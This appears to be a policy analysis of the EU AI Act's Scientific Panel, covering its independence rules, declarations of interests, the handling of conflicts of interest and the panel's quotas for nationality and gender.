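None of these four organisations asked the Commission to let members hold financial interests in providers. The change to the independence rule is more puzzling because the Commission did accept another of Future of Life Institute's requests, which was to let a simple majority of members, rather than a qualified majority, issue a qualified alert.

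LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news report from the week after adoption, describes the change from requiring the absence of any conflict of interest to a narrower requirement of independence from providers. It points out that work for rights holders or think tanks does not expressly count against an expert. It mistakenly says the rule covers only providers of general-purpose models, when the text also covers providers of AI systems.

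Neither the regulation's recitals nor LexisNexis gives a reason for the change, but there were practical reasons to make it. A pension fund with shares in Microsoft or Alphabet could have counted as a financial interest. The term "other interests" had no clear limit, and might have covered a professor who had once published with Google researchers and hoped to do so again. The Commission also had to fill up to 60 seats with people whose skills are scarce.

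Despite these difficulties, the Commission could have kept some restrictions on financial interests. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, restricts people who work for the food industry or hold investments in food businesses, and its *Trusted science* describes those restrictions as unconditional. The Commission could similarly have banned direct shareholdings in AI providers, with an exception for pension funds.

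### Whether other ties can disqualify a member

The Commission's draft banned financial interests, but the Commission later removed the ban, which suggests that a member may now own shares in a provider. The rest of Article 10 supports this reading. Paragraph 3 requires members to declare interests that could compromise them, not to give them up, so a member who declares a large shareholding has complied with that paragraph.

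On the other hand, Article 68(2)(b) of the AI Act requires independence in general terms, and the Commission cannot use the implementing regulation to relax a condition set by Parliament and the Council. On this view, Article 10(2) names two kinds of tie that are incompatible with independence and leaves the Commission to judge the rest case by case. A member could therefore satisfy Article 10(2) without meeting the Act's independence requirement.

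The Commission's later rules support this second view. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission checks whether an evaluator is independent under Article 68(2)(b), it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

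The Commission has interpreted the same words in the Act more broadly for evaluators than it did for panel members 16 months earlier. It must take these factors into account, but none of them automatically excludes an evaluator. Stricter checks are arguably justified, because evaluators may receive as much access to a model as the provider's own employees. But one person can hold both roles, because the Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators without a further call for applications. A panel member whose consulting contract with Google ended two months ago meets Article 10(2), yet the Commission would have to weigh that contract before letting them evaluate a model.

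The broader reading of Article 68(2)(b) is probably legally correct. It lets the Commission reject a candidate with a large shareholding, but candidates cannot tell from it in advance what the limit is.

### Eight hypothetical candidates

The table applies the wording of Article 10(2) and the 2025 call to eight invented candidates. Even where an entry reads "permits", the Commission could object under the Act's general independence requirement.

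| Candidate | Implementing regulation | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee on leave | Excludes | Excludes |
| Former employee who kept shares | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Unpaid adviser to a company | Leaves open | Excludes if there is a contract |
| Professor whose university receives a company grant | Permits | Permits |
| Evaluator whose employer has a contract with a company | Permits | Permits |
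| Researcher with free model credits | Leaves open | Excludes if read literally |
| Researcher whose donor owns shares in an AI company | Permits | Permits |
| Founder of a small AI firm | Excludes | Excludes |

An employee on leave from an AI provider would have had to resign before applying. Leave usually suspends the work, and often the salary, but the employment contract continues. Even a generous reading of the rule's closing words would not make the employee eligible, because someone who expects to return to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

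A past job at an AI provider does not bar someone from the panel once it has ended, but shares kept from that job are harder to classify. Someone who buys a listed company's shares on the stock exchange has no contract with that company in the ordinary sense, so Article 10(2) permits the holding. Employees of private AI companies often receive shares or options under an agreement with the company, which may restrict sales and stay in force after they leave. That looks like a contractual relationship, and it could affect independence because the member loses money if the company's value falls. Yet candidates must list larger shareholdings on the declaration form in the 2025 call, and a "yes" does not automatically disqualify them. Two members with equally valuable holdings might therefore be treated differently because one bought shares on the exchange and the other received them under an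 agreement with the company.

The rule does not mention payment, so whether an unpaid adviser to a provider satisfies it depends on whether they have a contract. Someone who has signed an advisory agreement with duties on both sides probably has one. Someone who talks to a company's safety team every month without signing anything probably doesn't, although the company may have just as much influence on them. The rule therefore has the awkward effect of favouring advisers who keep things informal over those who put the terms in writing. The regulation does not define a contractual relationship, and national laws differ on when an unpaid promise is binding.

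When a company funds a professor's research through a grant to the university, the agreement normally binds the company and the university, not the professor. The rule therefore permits the tie, even if the money pays for the professor's own laboratory. That could change if the company asked the professor to sign the agreement personally. The October 2024 draft might have excluded the professor, depending on how broadly the Commission interpreted "other interests".

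At a small evaluation organisation, one AI provider's fees could pay a large part of everyone's salary, yet an employee who has signed nothing with that provider satisfies Article 10(2). A provider that gives individual evaluators access to its internal systems may ask each of them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would give them contracts of their own.

The 2026 rules for evaluators deal with this case better. They refer to shared governance and management, which makes most sense for organisations, so the Commission apparently expects to appoint some organisations as evaluators. If it appointed this evaluator's employer, it would have to consider the employer's contract with the company. If it appointed the evaluator alone, it would still have to consider shared resources, but it is unclear from the rules whether an employer's income counts as one.

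A researcher who uses free credits from an AI company generally has to accept the company's terms, which creates a contract. Under the regulation, that contract matters only if it could affect the researcher's independence. A few hundred euros' worth of credits, available to any academic who asks, probably could not, but credits that are worth more than the researcher's annual budget and that the company can decline to renew plausibly could. The call does not make this distinction. Read literally, it excludes researchers in both situations, along with a ChatGPT subscriber.

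A researcher might be funded by a donor who owns shares in an AI provider. The donor is not itself a provider, so the grant creates no contract with one. Even the draft might have let this candidate through, because the donor, not the researcher, has the financial interest in the provider. To cover such a tie, the Commission would need to rely on the Act's general wording and decide how large the donor's holding must be before it matters.

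**The founder of a small AI firm.** A founder who still runs the firm normally works for it as an employee or as a director under contract. Once the firm has released a product, the founder is tied to a provider and the rule excludes them. Founders who trade without a company are providers themselves, because the definition includes individuals. The firm's size and its distance from frontier models make no difference, at least under the call. Under the regulation, the founder of a firm that makes an app for spotting crop diseases could make only a weak argument that the work has no bearing on the panel's, because the panel also helps national authorities supervise ordinary AI systems. A founder whose firm only advises clients about other companies' AI is not a provider.

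The rule excludes some people with small conflicts of interest and may admit others with larger ones. The maker of the crop app has little to gain from a decision about a frontier model but cannot join, while a former OpenAI researcher with valuable OpenAI shares might be able to. The Commission has a reason to want the researcher, who probably knows far more about how such models work. But eligibility depends mostly on who signed a contract with whom, not on a comparison of each candidate's knowledge and financial interest.

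### Recent and future jobs

Neither the regulation nor the call sets a cooling-off period, meaning a minimum gap between leaving a company and joining the panel. A researcher could have left OpenAI on Friday 12 September 2025 and applied on Sunday 14 September, the last day for applications. The declaration form covers jobs from the past five years, so the Commission would have known about the OpenAI job, but no provision disqualifies an applicant for having held such a job recently.

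There are good reasons not to require a long gap between leaving an AI provider and joining the panel. Much of what insiders know concerns current training methods and recent failures, and it dates quickly. After a two-year wait, a researcher's knowledge might be of models that nobody uses any more. However, a researcher who left two days ago would probably have close friends at the company and might hope to go back. The Commission can take this into account when it selects members, but it has no fixed standard to apply.

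The rule also sets no waiting period after a member's term, so a member may join a provider the day after it ends. Article 10(2) does not stop a member who is discussing a job with Google from working on a question about Google's models, because the member has no contract with Google until they accept an offer. The declaration form does require members to report upcoming activities, which may cover an agreed job but less clearly covers one still under discussion.

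The duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 of the EU treaty still binds members after they leave the panel. It bars them from passing a rival's confidential documents to a new employer, but it does not address the possibility that they were lenient towards that employer while still on the panel.

The Commission watches the experts whom companies hire to defend them more closely than it watches former panel members. Under the 2026 rules, a company facing a possible fine can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read documents in the Commission's file that the company may see only in redacted form. If one of these advisers takes a job with that company, or with another company active in the same markets, during the investigation or within three years of its end, the adviser must promptly tell the Commission the terms. The implementing regulation does not require this of a former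 panel member who has read a provider's confidential documents as a rapporteur.

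## Declarations of interests and the check before appointment

The ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers leaves the Commission to judge most other ties, such as shares, grants and past employment. The Commission relies largely on candidates to report these ties. Each applicant to the Scientific Panel completed a declaration of interests with eight questions. The form covers many kinds of ties but has no field for amounts of money. A candidate can also complete it honestly without revealing who ultimately funds a non-profit employer. Research on medical advisers suggests that such details matter, because members of US drug committees favoured a company most when they sat on advisory boards for that company alone.

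### The eight questions

Candidates applied through an online survey. The European Commission required a letter of up to two pages on what they could contribute, a CV of preferably no more than four pages, and the declaration. It said it would reject any candidate who answered yes to a question without giving details.

The Commission copied almost every word of its form for AI candidates from the *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form*, which individual members of its expert groups complete whatever their field. The guidance for candidates still refers in one place to "the expert group or sub-group in question".

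| Question | Period | What candidates must declare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jobs and consultancy | Past five years | Employment, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts |
| 2. Decision-making and advisory roles | Past five years | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or work on a scientific advisory body with voting rights |
| 3. Research support | Past five years | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships and non-monetary support, for the candidate or their research entity |
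| 4. Investments | Current | More than €10,000 in one legal entity, or at least 5 per cent of its votes |
| 5. Intellectual property | Current | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
| 6. Public statements | Past five years for expert opinions and testimony; none stated for offices held | Opinions given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and posts that involved representing interests or defending an opinion |
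| 7. Close family | None stated | Relatives' interests that others could see as undermining the candidate's independence |
| 8. Anything else | None stated | Any other fact that others could see as undermining it |

Some of these questions cover more than the independence rule does. Free model credits count as non-monetary support under question 3, which has no minimum value. An adviser without a vote falls outside question 2 but has to declare the role under question 1. Question 6 applies to both critics and supporters of the industry, so a candidate who testified for a campaign group that wants to stop frontier AI development would have to declare that testimony.

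The investment question is narrower, and its threshold applies to each company separately. A candidate with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies has nothing to declare, while one with €11,000 in Microsoft must declare it. A candidate who sold shares in OpenAI the week before applying could also answer no. The figures resemble older American ones. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of how medical bodies handle conflicts, reports that two US research funders set their disclosure thresholds at $10,000 in annual income or 5 per cent of a company's equity.

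"Close family" means a spouse or registered partner, children and parents, but not siblings or unregistered partners. In Bak-Coleman's invented story, an evaluator gives his AI shares to his sister. He could answer no to questions 4 and 7. Only question 8 might require him to declare the gift, and only if he thought others would object to it.

The form omits several facts that would help a reader judge a tie. Under research support, candidates give the activity, its dates, the organisation's name and a description, so a €2,000 travel grant and a €2 million laboratory grant can look the same unless the candidate volunteers the sum. For shares above the threshold, candidates need only answer yes and give a description, whether the holding is worth €11,000 or €11 million. They also do not have to state what proportion of their income or laboratory budget comes from one source.

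### Non-profit evaluators and their donors

The form distinguishes a "legal entity" from a "body". A legal entity is a business, industry association, consultancy, research institution or other enterprise that gets a significant part of its funding from commercial sources. A body is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation. The definitions overlap, because a non-profit evaluator that earns much of its income from AI companies could be both. The Commission does not say what percentage of funding counts as significant.

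Read literally, question 1 covers paid work for a legal entity but only unpaid posts at a body, so an unpaid trustee of a non-profit evaluator would have to declare the role, while a salaried researcher there might not have to. This probably makes little difference, since the researcher's CV would show the job.

The treatment of donors matters more. Question 3 covers support from legal entities and bodies with an interest in the panel's field, so a candidate whose institute has a grant from a foundation that supports AI safety research should name the foundation. But the candidate does not have to say where the foundation's money came from, so a foundation that holds Anthropic shares looks the same on the form as one with no stake in AI.

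Question 3 does not cover gifts from individuals, because a person is neither a legal entity nor a body. A researcher at Transluce, which relies heavily on gifts from Anthropic employees, could therefore leave that money out of the answer on research support without breaking any instruction. The money arguably belongs under question 8, but the candidate has to decide whether it does.

Something similar has happened at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees include patient and consumer representatives alongside scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. They searched online for the advocacy groups in which each representative was active, then checked those groups' donors. At 38 per cent of meetings, at least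 one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, such a group received money from the company whose product was under review.

Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the relevant section of the FDA's form is titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the form and is easy to overlook. Question 8 of the panel's form, a single open question at the end, is also easy to overlook. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the representatives voted differently, so their figures show how common such ties are but not what harm they do.

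The panel's form does better on money that goes to an employer, because question 3 includes support for the candidate's "research entity". Medical bodies have often left such money out. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 95 organisations that wrote treatment guidelines for doctors, and 63 per cent of these organisations reported funding from biomedical companies. About half of their 290 guidelines had statements on committee members' finances, but only four had a statement on the organisation's finances. At a large university, though, it is unclear whether "research entity" means the laboratory or the whole university, and few professors could list every company that has supported the university.

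### How the Commission reviews the answers

If a candidate declares an interest, officials decide whether it is a conflict of interest, so a declaration alone does not disqualify anyone. The form defines a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise a member's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that people could reasonably perceive as doing so. The Commission can therefore reject a candidate for an appearance of bias, without concluding that they would give dishonest advice.

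The call has no criteria for this decision, but the Commission's general rules for expert groups do. Under the *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016), officials weigh the nature, type and magnitude of the interest and how far it could reasonably influence the person's advice. A manager at head-of-unit level or above decides and records the reasons. Those rules also cover similar bodies that EU lawmakers create, so they may apply to the panel. However, the panel's form cites only the AI Act as its legal basis, whereas the standard form cites the 2016 rules.

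If officials do follow them, they have to consider the magnitude of an interest without having asked for amounts. They may ask a candidate for more information when they are thinking of excluding that person from some or all of the work, but a large grant with a modest description might never lead them to ask.

The AI Office also checks public information, such as publications, for possible conflicts, but papers can omit industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five papers in its sample disclosed industry ties, while half had ties that the researchers could find and verify by hand. An official who relied on the disclosure statements would have missed about three in five of the papers with such ties. AI researchers may disclose their ties more often, but the call does not commit the AI Office to a search as thorough as the one in that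 study.

The reviewers also have an interest in the outcome. The 2016 rules normally give the assessment to the unit that runs the expert group. For the panel, the AI Office handled the selection and needs the members' skills. Its officials have a reason to be strict because they want a credible panel, but they lose an expert with every rejection.

When officials find a conflict, they can either refuse to appoint the candidate and explain the outcome of the assessment, or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, take no part in drafting opinions, or abstain from discussions and votes on particular items.

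When a panel member abstains from a vote on a qualified alert because of a conflict of interest, the abstention has the same effect as a vote against the alert, so it can help the company that caused the conflict. The Commission can avoid this only if the panel's voting rules exclude members with a conflict from the total used to decide whether the alert passes.

For ordinary expert groups, the European Commission's *Guidance for filling in the declaration of interests (DOI) form* also allows the person to be appointed openly as a representative of a shared stakeholder interest. The Commission left this option out of the panel's guidance, presumably because the panel has no such seats. ICCL had similarly suggested, in a footnote to its 2024 letter, that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum.

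### Updates and publication

Candidates had to update their declarations before appointment, or before joining the reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat. Members must submit a new form whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss a member who fails to do so, and the Commission then looks for a replacement on the reserve list.

No one has to confirm each year that a declaration is still correct. The European Ombudsman's *Request for Meeting and Documents into Strategic Inquiry OI/6/2014/NF* (2017) records an earlier dispute about this. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, had suggested that individual experts update their declarations every year. The Commission called this disproportionate where nothing had changed, and instead told the chairs of expert groups to remind members of their duty at the first meeting of each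 year. The Ombudsman found this satisfactory overall.

The implementing regulation does not even provide for the reminder, though the panel's own rules of procedure could. With two-year terms, a yearly update would add about 60 forms per term. The extra paperwork seems worthwhile, since members probably forget to report a new grant more often than they hide one.

Article 68(4) of the AI Act requires each declaration to be public. The European Commission publishes members' answers on the panel's web page in a single PDF, together with their biographies. But it also promised candidates technical measures to keep the forms out of search-engine results, so someone who searches for a member's name together with "OpenAI" may not find the declaration that mentions both.

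Privacy is a plausible justification for the promise. The forms can name candidates' spouses, parents and children, who did not apply themselves, and candidates have to tell these relatives that their details will appear online. The Commission could have protected relatives more narrowly by keeping only the family section out of search results.

Declarations also stay public only while a member serves, and the AI Office says it keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term of office. If a former member joins an AI company the year after leaving, outsiders may be unable to compare the new job with the old declaration unless someone saved a copy.

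The public cannot see the Commission's conclusions either. Article 12 of the implementing regulation requires the Secretariat to publish declarations, but not conflict assessments or restrictions. A journalist can learn that a member declared a grant from Google, but not whether officials considered it a conflict or barred the member from work on Google's models.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

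Publishing interests is meant to make advisers behave better or their audience more careful. Experiments give mixed evidence that it does. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews disclosure's unintended effects and argues that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, published by Cain and colleagues in 2011, advisers recommended sale prices for houses to people who had less information. The advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest, and Sah found the same when repeating the main study. Disclosure had little or no effect on how much the people they advised discounted the advice.

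One possible explanation is that advisers feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither hurts nor helps* tested this in a separate experiment and found that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure. Disclosure had no overall effect in that experiment.

In other experiments, Sah found that disclosure could decrease or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm in their setting was to put clients or themselves first. Panel members sign a commitment to act in the public interest, which probably puts them closer to the clients-first setting. They also advise officials who can compare several experts and ask for evidence, unlike a house buyer with one adviser. The harmful effects of disclosure are therefore less likely on the panel, but the experiments give little reason to expect that publishing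 declarations alone will make a conflicted member more objective.

Disclosure may do more good before anyone is appointed. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict. Candidates for the panel can end some of the ties covered by its form before they apply. For example, someone who sells their shares first can truthfully answer no to question 4. But a past job or grant stays on the form for five years whatever the candidate does, and a professor cannot hand back a department's grant from Microsoft. Disclosing ties like these helps only if officials act on the information.

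### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

ICCL and Zenner disagree about what officials should do with the information. ICCL follows Michaels's maxim and wants no conflicted experts on the panel. It argues that conflicts can't be actively managed when companies have so much influence in academia, and warns that providers could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel lacked objective impartiality. Zenner would accept industry ties as long as enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial.

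The AI Act's wording somewhat favours Zenner's view. Article 68(4), as reproduced on euaiact.com, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", and there would be no point in managing conflicts if every potential one barred a candidate. But the word "prevent" partly supports ICCL's view, and a policy the Act allows could still be unwise.

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether industry money affects expert judgement. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review of 75 studies covering more than 8,000 clinical trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry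 and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Industry-funded trials may produce more favourable results partly because companies fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

Votes on advisory committees are a closer parallel to the panel's work. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled three studies with 17,816 votes by committee members. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely as those without to vote to approve a drug or device (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.21). For committees with at least one conflicted member, the ratio was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), so chance could explain the difference.

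These are associations, and most of the 21 studies in the review did not adequately separate the effect of money from other differences, such as which drugs the committees were considering. However, 11 relied only on disclosed interests, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

An effect of that size supports Zenner where the whole panel votes. If members without ties side with a company half the time, and ten of the 60 members have ties that make them 1.14 times as likely to do so, those ties would add less than one vote to the company's side on average. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the consumer group Public Citizen found a similar result when it studied 221 FDA committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. The study found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Public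 Citizen still recommended that members with large conflicts stand aside.

Zenner's argument has less support outside the vote count. If unconflicted colleagues dilute bias, committees where most members have ties should show more bias than committees where few do. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no such difference, though they had too little data to rule one out. They also suggest that a committee's chair may influence its advice more than other members, but none of their studies could test this. On the EU panel, the same concern applies to a rapporteur who drafts an opinion with two colleagues.

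The most useful study for this dispute, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), separates members by the pattern of their ties. It covers 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The table converts its results into percentages, on the assumption that a member without ties votes for the sponsor, the company behind the drug, 60 per cent of the time.

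| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Illustrative chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

If AI experts behave similarly, a professor with a grant only from Google is a greater concern in a decision about Google than one with grants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. ICCL's approach would exclude both, and Zenner's would allow both as long as enough of their colleagues had no ties. Officials can tell the two professors apart because candidates must name each source of support on the panel's form.

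The comparison fails when the companies want the same thing. An FDA committee usually votes on one company's product, and a rival may gain if the committee votes against it. The Scientific Panel also advises on classification and test methods, and most large providers would probably welcome a higher threshold for systemic risk. On such questions, an expert with money from three companies could be less independent than an expert with money from one.

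How strict the Commission can be depends on the supply of experts. Zenner reports that hundreds of people applied for the 60 seats, which weakens the argument that the panel had to accept whoever was available. But the total does not show how many applicants could assess a frontier model, and ICCL does not estimate how many of those who could would remain eligible under a ban on all industry ties.

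Medical institutions have mostly ended up between the two positions. Nejstgaard and colleagues report that *The New England Journal of Medicine* does not accept editorials or narrative reviews from authors with major conflicts (more than $10,000), and that *The Lancet* does not let people write commentaries or reviews if they own shares in the relevant company or work for it. The FDA tightened its criteria in 2008, which may explain why a study limited to later meetings found a weaker link between conflicts and votes than earlier studies had.

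That middle course would suit the panel better than ICCL's rule or Zenner's. The Commission would exclude candidates who hold substantial shares in a provider or sit on a provider's advisory board, paid or not, since candidates can give up these personal ties. It would manage research grants case by case, because a ban would exclude many academics who cannot easily avoid their university's funding. To do this fairly, officials would need to know the size of each grant and how much of the candidate's laboratory depends on it.

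## Selection by expertise, nationality and gender

The Commission had to choose panel members for their skill and independence while also spreading the 60 seats across the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) and aiming for a balance of men and women. The EEA consists of the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its nationals hold 49 seats and other nationals hold 11. The quotas probably kept out few of the people best able to evaluate frontier models, mainly because they are based on nationality, regardless of where people work.

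### Eight areas of expertise

The AI Act requires panel members to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. The implementing regulation adds sociotechnical expertise and knowledge of AI's impacts, which opens the panel to lawyers and social scientists. In the 2025 call, the European Commission required candidates to show expertise in at least one of eight listed areas.

| Area | Some of the call's examples |
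|---|---|
| Evaluating what models can do, tend to do and cause | Benchmarks, red teaming, fundamental rights assessments, economic analysis, forecasting |
| Risk assessment methods | Risk modelling, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) |
| Technical mitigations and good practice | Safety training, filters, watermarks on AI-generated content, internal audits |
| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; discrimination |
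| Cyber offence | Finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, autonomous attacks |
| Providers' own security | Theft or leaks of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, AI that improves itself |
| Measuring computation | Checking providers' claims about the computation used in training |

Some of these areas depend on inside knowledge much more than others. A law professor can study how a chatbot affects fundamental rights from outside the company that built it. But judging whether that company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model requires experience defending a similar target, which people mostly gain in industry or government.

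The call set no minimum number of members for any area, so it would have allowed a panel of 60 specialists in economic forecasting. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the web version of its response to the draft rules, proposed proportionate representation across fields, with enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models. The European Commission did not adopt that text. The Commission says the members it chose cover all eight areas, but it does not say how many work in each. The number matters for conflicts of interest because, if only two members understand providers' security and one has a tie to the company in question, the panel has to rely on the other.

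The panel's early work draws on some areas of expertise more than others. According to the European Commission, members discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at their meeting on 23 November 2026. The topics did not include measuring computation, although the Act's main threshold for systemic risk depends on it.

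Candidates also needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. The call does not define equivalent experience. Accepting equivalent experience in place of a PhD helps people who went straight from a first degree to testing models, but the requirement for scientific impact may work against those who did so inside a company. A researcher who spent five years finding faults in unreleased models may have no publications to cite because the employer kept the findings confidential. Resigning to satisfy the independence rule would not make that work public.

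### The arithmetic of the quotas

Article 3(4) of the implementing regulation requires the European Commission to appoint at least one and no more than three nationals of each EEA country, and to fill at least four-fifths of the seats with EEA nationals.

Four-fifths of the panel's 60 seats is 48, which leaves at most 12 for nationals of non-EEA countries. If each of the 30 EEA countries has one member and non-EEA nationals fill all 12 of their seats, 18 seats remain for second and third members from EEA countries. No country can take more than two of those, so at least nine countries must share them. The cap of three per country cannot leave the panel short of members, since 30 countries with three members each would fill 90 seats.

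The regulation does not cap the number of members from any one country outside the EEA, so a panel with 12 Americans would comply. The Commission's page on the panel describes a limit of three nationals "from each country", which is stricter if it also applies outside the EEA.

The rule has two exceptions. The Commission need not appoint a national of a country with no applicant who meets the call's criteria. It may also depart from the rule if following it would leave relevant areas of expertise without sufficiently comprehensive coverage.

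As worded, Article 3(4) applies both exceptions to the maximum as well as the minimum. If the only suitable applicants who could verify claims about training computation were four Germans, each with a different method that the panel needed, the article would apparently let the Commission appoint all four. Recital 4, however, states that "in any event" there should be no more than three from each country. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the Commission could defend appointing the fourth German. Neither exception applies to the four-fifths requirement, which is in a separate, unconditional sentence.

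The Future of Life Institute's November 2024 reproduction of Article 3(4) contains only the first exception. If that was the draft's wording, the Commission added the second exception after the consultation, in which the ACM had warned that some skills in high demand might exist only in certain regions.

Swiss nationals do not count towards the four-fifths. Among European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries, the regulation includes only those in the EEA, and Switzerland is not. Zenner counts Swiss nationals anyway, and the European Commission may have encouraged the mistake by referring loosely in its June 2025 notice to experts from "the EU or EFTA Member States". The Future of Life Institute calculated that one member per country would leave 29 seats, which implies 31 countries and suggests that it counted Switzerland too. Despite the strength of Swiss AI research, Swiss applicants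 competed with Americans, Britons and everyone else for the 12 places open to other nationals.

### Gender balance

The Act requires fair gender representation. Under Article 3(5) of the implementing regulation, the Commission must ensure gender balance "to the extent possible" and, between equally qualified candidates, must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a numerical target.

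The gender preference can settle only a few appointments. An expert on biological weapons and an expert on training computation may be equally distinguished, but if the panel lacks one of those skills, the Commission has a reason to choose the expert who has it, regardless of gender. The nationality rules reduce the number of ties further. If the last seat could go to a man from a country without a member or to an equally qualified woman from a country that already has one, the minimum of one member per country favours the man. The regulation does not specify which rule prevails. The Commission could argue that the minimum leaves it no choice, so the gender preference does not apply.

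Applicants had to state their sex, so the Commission has the gender figures. Its public list gives each member's nationality but no gender count, and inferring gender from first names would be guesswork. Readers can therefore check the geographical rule far more easily than the gender rule.

### The dispute over national quotas

Zenner wrote in October 2025, after applications had closed and before the Commission had chosen anyone, that Member States had pressured the Commission into including the quotas. Member States could apply such pressure because Article 68(1) of the Act requires the Commission to adopt the panel's rules through the examination procedure, in which a committee of national representatives votes on the text and can block it.

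The timing suggests that any pressure began early. ACM already discussed the cap of three in its comments of November 2024, so at least that part was in the Commission's draft before the public consultation. Governments may have demanded it in private, or officials may have expected the demand and met it in advance. Zenner does not name a government that insisted. The Act requires fair geographical representation, so the Commission needed some rule on geography in any case, though not necessarily a seat for every country.

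Zenner objects to the quotas mainly because qualified experts are scarce. Research on the most advanced models is a young field, and he doubts that every small country, such as Malta or Cyprus, has someone fully prepared to help Europe with it. He argues that earlier EU expert groups consisted of AI generalists who knew public administration better than the technology, with mixed results. He prefers internationally known researchers with a record of following frontier developments and testing companies' claims.

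He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who could do the detailed work, and warned against a "panel of retirees". His model was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose vice-chairs, he said, brought practical knowledge and put in countless hours. He urged the Commission to use the exception for gaps in expertise and to be wary of Member States' recommendations. Governments could make these formally through the call, which let applicants attach an optional statement from a national authority attesting to their scientific expertise. The Commission still had to assess that expertise.

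Legitimacy is probably the best argument for the quotas. The panel's advice can lead to new duties for a company whose models people use in all 30 countries, and governments may accept those duties more easily if the experts come from more than a few large states. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute supported a member from every country and a cap to stop some states from being overrepresented. It also wanted places for non-EEA nationals, but with EEA experts holding the casting vote.

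The panel's composition only partly achieves that. Twelve members from outside the EEA would be too few to issue a qualified alert or authorise a request for information on their own. But when EEA nationals disagree, the other members can decide the result. If 25 of the present 49 EEA nationals supported an alert, it would still need votes from at least six of the 11 other members to reach the required 31.

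A second argument concerns national capacity. According to the regulation's recitals, the panel should reinforce national authorities by giving them access to expert support, and a member who knows the local language and regulators could make that support more useful. Yet the Commission assigns members to tasks based on expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and similar factors, which do not include nationality. A request from Malta could go to three people who have never worked there, and a Maltese member might spend the whole term on questions about OpenAI. Any gain in national capacity would come mostly from what members living in their home country pass on to colleagues there.

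Quotas might also make the panel more independent by reducing its reliance on a few research centres. Colleagues often share funders, friends and opinions, and one company's grant to a large laboratory could tie several members to that company at once. Limiting members by nationality is a crude way to prevent this, since leading centres recruit from all over Europe.

### The panel by nationality

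A count of the Commission's list gives 49 EEA nationals, one more than the minimum.

| Members per country | EEA countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
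| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two members each. Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu says every EEA country has at least one expert, but the list has nobody from Liechtenstein. The Commission's page does not explain why. Liechtenstein has only about 40,000 inhabitants, so the most likely reason is that no suitable person applied. If so, the Commission may never have used the exception that Zenner recommended.

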